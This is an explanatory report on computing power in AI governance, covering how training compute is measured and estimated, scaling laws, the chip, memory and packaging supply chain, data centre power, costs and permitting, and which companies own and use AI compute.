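# Computing power and infrastructure in AI governance and in teaching about it

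## What compute is and how it is measured

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). The word can mean the arithmetic itself, the speed at which machines do it, or the stock of chips that do it. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of all three. Their developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once, in data centres that can draw about a gigawatt of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), that would power roughly a million American homes. Much of the public data on compute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects figures on AI models and hardware.

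Hardware on this scale is expensive, and few companies have it. Governments have begun to base policies on this. Some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, and several countries pay for computing capacity that their own researchers can use. Such policies are called compute governance, which means using control over computing hardware, or information about it, to influence how people develop and use AI. Courses on AI governance cover it and introduce a few units and rules of thumb early on.

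### Data, algorithms and compute

AI systems are built from three technical inputs, data, algorithms and compute, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the AI triad. Data is what a system learns from, such as text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the procedures, meaning the system's design and the method by which it learns. Compute carries out those procedures on the data. Some lists add human capital as a fourth input, because skilled people have to bring the other three together.

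The inputs can partly substitute for one another. When researchers find a better algorithm, the same result takes less compute. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite estimates that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. Some specialised systems also achieve impressive results with little hardware. Sastry and colleagues admit that they look only at deep learning, a particularly compute-intensive branch of AI, which biases their analysis toward finding compute important. They defend this choice on the grounds that deep learning dominates both the products and the policy debate.

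Developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model. A modern language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training a model mostly happens once, while inference uses little compute per answer but continues for as long as people use the model. Across a company, the two can use similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half research and development, which includes training, and half inference.

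### Counting operations

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training runs take so many of them that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. The compute used to train a model is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Writers often abbreviate both as "FLOPs" or "FLOPS", so the reader has to work out which they mean.

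A simple rule gives the approximate training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models process text. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show where the six comes from. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

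For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has a similar parameter count and dataset size, from which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rule leaves out some arithmetic used in attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, but the amount stays small when the model is large and the texts are short, as is the case for most of training. The rule also assumes that every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N has to be the number of parameters used per token.

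### From operations to chips

The speed of a chip determines how many chips a training run needs and how long it takes. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. No chip sustains its peak through a training run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Suppose an H100 averages 40% of its peak, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Then 100,000 H100s together do 4 × 10^19 operations per second and take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to do 10^26 operations. The same chips would finish the 400-billion-parameter model in a little over ten days.

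The 40% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At those rates the run would take 33 to 78 days instead of 29. The 29-day estimate also depends on all 100,000 chips working on one job without breakdowns, and on the developer training in 16-bit arithmetic. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, so the same run in 8-bit arithmetic might take half as long.

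At 40% of peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which would put the cost of the run at roughly $100 million to $210 million.

### Counting hardware

Companies own mixtures of Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and others, so adding up their holdings requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this basis, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. If all of it could work on one run at the speed in the example above, it would perform 10^26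 FLOP in about two days.

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length makes the score nearly independent of the number format. For example, a chip that is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score with either format.

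Both H100-equivalents and TPP rest on peak speed from a specification sheet, and both ignore memory and the links between chips. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, yet Denain and Wu expect it to do less work in practice. The omission can matter more for inference. A summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that even plain FLOP/s figures are not comparable between GPUs and some newer designs, such as FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, because the newer designs do more computation per unit of data with each operation.

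Data centres are also measured by power, in megawatts or gigawatts. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment in a data centre can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. It matters which power figure a source gives, because Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, since servers, networks and the building also need electricity. IT power lies between the chips' rated power and the data centre's total power.

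Power capacity does not account for how efficient the chips are. OpenAI has disclosed a capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Over those two years, power grew nine- to tenfold and computing power about seventeenfold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The conversion depends on guesses about which chips OpenAI was using, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

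### Scaling laws

Developers want this much compute because of a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. As a model gets larger and trains on more data, its loss falls along a smooth curve. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a widely used form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the curve to results from training runs. If α were 0.3, a model ten times larger would halve the second term, and the next halving would take another factor of ten. Gains from scale are therefore predictable, but each one takes more compute than the last.

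Because training compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of training text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Before then, developers had tended to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

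Scaling laws are curves fitted to past results. They predict loss, which is only loosely related to usefulness. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues collect cases where usefulness does not track loss. Ability on some tasks stays flat as models grow and then jumps. On others it levels off while loss keeps falling, and on a few tests larger models do worse than smaller ones. Forecasters therefore often predict loss from compute, then use a second fitted curve to predict test scores from loss. A figure for training compute is good evidence of the resources used to make a model, but weaker evidence of what the model can do. It also goes out of date quickly because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations.

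### How fast training compute has grown

The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026. It has doubled every 5.2 months and increased by a factor of about 10,000 in total. The growth comes from using more chips in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. Training costs have risen more slowly, by 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in compute is four to six times a year, which over five years compounds to an increase of between about 1,000 and nearly 8,000 times.

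The compute used to train AI models began rising well before chatbots. According to Epoch AI's data, it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. The same data put the training of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and that of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.1 × 10^23. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

Most of the recent figures for training compute are outsiders' estimates, because the leading companies seldom publish the size of their models or datasets. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, grades each entry by how certain it is.

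| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameter count and dataset size | High precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware, company statements | High precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low precision |
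| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| o3 | OpenAI | No figure | Likely base model and OpenAI's resources | Speculative |

Estimating compute from test scores is the least direct of these methods. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for DeepSeek-v2. Published figures for the same model can differ by more than that average. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is about three times its figure for GPT-4, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a factor of ten.

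Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions in a note that data on closed frontier models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are limited after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore better supported up to that point than after it.

### Compute beyond the first training run

A model's training compute usually means the compute used in the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers spend far more on compute for other research and development. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese firms. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic training data and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments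 leave chips idle more often.

The final run has also changed. Until about 2023, developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the next-token prediction that produces a base model. OpenAI increased pre-training compute by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Since then, developers have put much more effort into training the base model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, for example in mathematics or programming, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and uses less of the chips' capacity than pre-training does. The 6ND rule leaves out this compute if D includes only the pre-training text.

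OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case of the shift. Its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI concentrated on the stages after pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. The total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably still higher, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A law that counts only the final run would therefore rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop.

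Reinforcement learning of this kind produces reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. This moves compute from training into use. Generating each token takes about 2N operations, so for the 400-billion-parameter model an answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes twenty times as much, not counting the extra compute needed for attention over a long text. At a billion answers a day, it would take 90 days for the short answers to use as much compute as training the model did, and four and a half days for the long ones.

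Compute may shift further from training toward use. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models and finds that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Reinforcement learning could grow that fast for a while because it started from almost nothing. Ord expects most later gains from this kind of training to require longer reasoning, which uses more compute every time the model runs. The evidence comes from one company's models, and a more efficient training method could change the ratio.

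## How chips, data centres and electricity become computing capacity

Training and inference both need chips, servers to hold them, buildings to house the servers, and electricity. Different companies control different steps on the way from raw silicon to a working data centre. Some steps have dozens of suppliers, but others have one to three, and a shortage at one of those steps delays every company further along the chain, however much money it has.

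### Making the processor

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Other machines etch the pattern and add material, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it.

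ASML also sells a newer type of machine, high-NA EUV, which prints even finer patterns. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, plans to adopt it only in 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports the plan. Until then, TSMC's output depends on the type of EUV machine it already uses.

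Chipmaking equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive after it is ordered, compared with three to six months before, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Those figures are for equipment in general, and EUV machines usually take longer. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned for. It reportedly stopped negotiating discounts and ordered at existing prices to get the equipment on time.

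TSMC is nearly the only supplier at the fabrication step. Wei told investors in October that almost all AI chips come from its factories, according to UDN's *AI晶片需求強勁 魏哲家：上修今年全年營收增幅至44%* (2026). The main exception is Huawei, which US export rules cut off from TSMC and which has its chips made in China. TSMC's most advanced production lines, which it calls 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, were both short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple took most of that capacity, so AI chips were competing with phone and laptop chips for the same factories. Amazon's chip designers also secured a larger allocation.

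Expanding chip production takes well over a year even for TSMC, which expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In October, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with mass production planned for the first half of 2028. Its second Arizona factory is built, but TSMC is still installing equipment and expects to start production there in the third quarter of 2027. Most of the factories that will make AI chips in 2027 were therefore standing or under construction by the end of 2026.

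### Memory and packaging

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reduce the time that processors spend waiting for data. HBM consists of ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Three companies supply it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix had 58% a quarter earlier, so the balance can shift quickly.

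New entrants have a harder time. China's CXMT had 9% of the wider DRAM market in the third quarter, but the research firm Counterpoint expects that share to fall as Korean companies start shipping the latest generation of HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Buyers now reserve memory years in advance. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering half or more of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026). Companies without such agreements have to compete for the rest. SK hynix benefits from this, with an operating margin of 80% on revenue more than four times that of a year earlier, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (2026).

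The processor and the memory then have to be joined. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring, and mounts the result on a base that connects to the rest of the server. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two large pieces of processor silicon and eight stacks of memory. Larger packages are harder to assemble and take longer to test, so the same test equipment gets through fewer chips. Blackwell reportedly needs three to four times as long to test as the H100's generation did, and Nvidia's next design, Rubin, may need up to seven times as long.

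TSMC dominates this step too. In July 2026 Wei called its CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026), drawing on the Taiwanese press, forecasts that capacity will double from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. Intel's rival method could by then handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000, about a sixth of TSMC's capacity. Other estimates show TSMC's capacity growing faster, to 227,000 wafers a month in 2027, but none of these figures comes from TSMC.

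Packaging also limits what a new factory can achieve on its own. TSMC's Arizona site can make advanced wafers but cannot package them, so TSMC flies them to Taiwan to finish them. The site therefore does not yet give the United States a complete domestic supply of AI chips.

### Chip design and the shortage of 2026

AI chip companies mostly design their chips and pay other companies to make them. Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's sales data. AMD and Huawei have smaller shares. Nvidia faces more competition than TSMC because large cloud companies can design their own chips, but Nvidia's rivals need the same factories, memory and packaging.

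Nvidia's sales are the most visible sign of demand. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Revenue depends on prices as well as quantities, so Nvidia did not necessarily ship twice as much computing power. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on the November earnings call that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

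Nvidia's purchases are better evidence of where the shortage lies. At the end of the quarter it had promised its suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory agreements. It expects to spend $203 billion of the total in its 2028 fiscal year, which runs from early 2027 to early 2028.

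Several steps in chip production limited supply in 2026. TSMC's customers were short of packaging in July, and of both packaging and advanced wafers in September. By the autumn, the largest new commitments were for memory. All three come between the bare wafer and the finished chip, and easing one shortage would have left another limiting supply. Much of the evidence comes from suppliers, who benefit when customers believe in a shortage, and from trade reports citing unnamed sources, but a company that promises $390 billion in advance evidently believes the shortage is real.

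The shortage may last. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's hardware can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. They call the comparison difficult, and Epoch AI publishes it as informal commentary.

### From servers to a working site

Finished chips go into servers along with ordinary processors, more memory and networking equipment. In a common Nvidia design, 72 GPUs share one rack and work almost as a single machine, and further network links join thousands of racks. Several manufacturers, including Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan, assemble the racks. Nvidia competes with Broadcom and others to supply the networking equipment. This step is relatively quick. Nvidia's largest customers had its new Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous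 generation.

Every layer of equipment adds to the electricity needed to run a chip. The first group of chips at Colossus 2 consisted of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, whose servers could draw 210 megawatts (MW), or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for the remaining computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. Cooling and other overheads add about 20% at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 40% elsewhere. The total for these chips would be about 290 to 335 MW.

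The building needs no exotic technology, and many firms can construct one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt (GW) of total power. Sites open in stages, and Epoch AI assumes that a building starts working about 150 days after its roof is finished, once contractors have fitted the interior, installed the racks and connected the network.

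The New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, follows the usual pattern. Crews began clearing the land in February 2024. Seven buildings were running by June 2025 with 398 MW of IT power, and sixteen by March 2026 with 910 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The next fourteen buildings are due in early 2028.

Colossus 2 was built faster, though not as fast as planned. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to reach a gigawatt of total power in February 2026, twelve months after work began. The later timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in mid-June, so the site must have reached a gigawatt of total power between those dates, two to four months late. Projected dates for unfinished sites need at least that much margin for delay.

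### What a large site costs

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, such as land, buildings, and electrical and cooling equipment. Its current model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for construction. IT power is 14% larger than server power, so the earlier estimate is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is nearly the same as the current one.

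Colossus 2 now has 1,246 MW of IT power. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site costs $47 billion (1.246 × 38), with about $32 billion for hardware and $15 billion for construction. The older figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power gives almost the same total, $48 billion, because 1,246 MW of IT power is about 1,093 MW of server power.

The next table applies the $38 billion rate to the five largest of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* database.

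| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | $39 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 | $26 billion |
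| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | $24 billion |

These costs are rough estimates because Epoch AI uses the same price per watt for every type of chip. On this basis, an H100-equivalent costs about $48,000 at New Carlisle and $32,000 at Colossus 2. But New Carlisle runs Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, so Amazon does not pay Nvidia's profit margin, which is about 75% of the sale price before operating expenses. The real difference could be much smaller, and New Carlisle could even cost less per H100-equivalent than Colossus 2.

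Few organisations can pay such sums. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course for $770 billion in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that this spending would exceed the companies' cash from operations in the third quarter, so they would have to cover the difference from savings, borrowing or investors. Nvidia has begun to back the expansion with its own credit, including $105 billion of support for a single Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion nevertheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

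### How fast the largest sites grow

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, growing 3.3-fold a year. The trend is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied the underlying estimates within their likely errors, it got growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Later growth fits the central figure well. The leading site went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to nearly 1.5 million in late November 2026, which is also a doubling every seven months.

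The record for IT power has grown more slowly than computing capacity, doubling every ten months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. The difference is due to better chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, and 2.3 × 1.4 is about 3.2, close to the annual growth factor for computing capacity. Companies have therefore gained most of their extra capacity by using more electricity, and a smaller part by using more efficient chips.

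Chip efficiency also explains why, for part of 2026, the site with the most power did not have the most compute. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first with 1,037 MW and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. But Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, which do about one and a half times as much arithmetic per megawatt as the Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle. By late November SpaceXAI had expanded Colossus 2, which now leads on both measures.

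New Carlisle's lead in power was uncertain, because the estimates for the two sites were less than 10% apart and Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap in compute is more reliable, since SpaceX disclosed the number and type of many of the chips.

Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to its earlier trend, when sites in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Richland Parish, Louisiana, open with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more each. Such plans can change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it expected the site to be complete in the second quarter of 2028.

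### Electricity and permission to build

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw 20.4 GW in total, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. They typically use 60% to 80% of that power, so they draw about 12 to 16 GW on average. The database covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

A developer that wants several hundred megawatts has to apply to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers then study whether the existing power stations, lines and transformers can serve the new load without cutting off anyone else. If not, the developer waits for upgrades, often behind other applicants, in what is called the grid queue. New transmission lines can take longer to plan and build than the data centre they supply, so a company can have chips and a finished building and still be unable to switch the chips on. NDTV's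 *Nvidia Reports $115 Billion In First Earnings Without Jensen Huang* reports that Kress listed "data center readiness" first among the things Nvidia's sales outlook depends on.

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. The turbines need permits of their own because they pollute the air. SpaceXAI used turbines and large batteries for Colossus 2. The site is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the company put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Nearly all sites that generate their own electricity eventually connect to the grid, so on-site generation is mostly a way to start sooner.

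Even a site with a grid connection needs local permission. American developers typically need building, water and air-quality permits. They need the air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators give off fumes. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the next phase at New Carlisle on an air-quality permit that Amazon filed in May 2026. The phase would add 888 MW of IT power and about 930,000 H100-equivalents, more computing capacity than the whole site has now. A seemingly routine decision about generators can therefore affect as much computing capacity as any rule written for AI.

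A government can also stop construction. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019, largely because of the electricity they used, and when it reopened applications in 2022 it initially offered about 60 MW. Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, partly because of the pause and partly because land there is cheaper. By autumn 2026 a single site in Johor, DayOne's Nusajaya, had 473 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI, nearly eight times what Singapore had offered. The case suggests that a moratorium limits local capacity much more reliably than total capacity.

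The computing capacity that a decision allows is simple to estimate. If a town or grid operator approves 100 MW of total power, 71 to 83 MW remain for computing equipment after cooling and other overheads. That supports roughly 56,000 to 66,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's efficiency, or about 85,000 to 99,000 at Colossus 2's. With 99,000 H100-equivalents averaging 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month. The hardware and buildings would cost about $3 billion.

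The same power supply can support more compute as chips become more efficient. If the owner replaces the chips after two years, and efficiency has kept improving by 40% a year, the same 100 MW supports almost twice as much compute. The owner has to buy new hardware, which made up about two thirds of the original cost, but needs no new power line and may need no new permit.

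## Which companies have enough compute to build advanced AI

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that build models with them. Oracle, for example, owns many AI chips and mainly rents them out, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips but are among the largest users. Which companies have enough compute therefore depends on whether we count the chips they own or the chips they use.

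### Who owns the chips

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, with roughly five million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPUs, which made up about three quarters of its computing power. Meta had about a tenth of the world total. CoreWeave, whose business is almost entirely renting out AI chips, was probably the largest owner of Nvidia chips after these five, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents.

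Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides Nvidia's chips among its customers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI checks the results against the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was investing more in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

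By this method, the five hyperscalers hold around 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips. Their share of all AI compute is higher because Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips when the designer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. It leaves out unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It also defines ownership informally, assigning all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI even though outside investors own part of it. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips belongs to companies that Epoch AI cannot list in full, many of them small cloud providers.

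The figures for China are the least reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers officially bought Nvidia chips worth about 400,000 H100-equivalents from 2022 onwards. It separately estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. This uncertainty is unlikely to change the finding that five companies own well over half of the world's AI compute.

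### Who uses them

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or not.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosures of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Assumed share of Google's chips |
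| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. DeepMind's figure is particularly uncertain because Google also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the total that Google had in operation, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Largely guessing, Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, since businesses buy access to them there, and 57% of the other half. That gives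 DeepMind 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

The figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Reported spending suggests a wider gap. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But Anthropic may have paid less per chip, or added most of its capacity late in the year.

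The two figures also cover slightly different compute. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and run them on their own hardware. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but probably not for OpenAI. Including it might raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%, though OpenAI could not have moved that compute into research.

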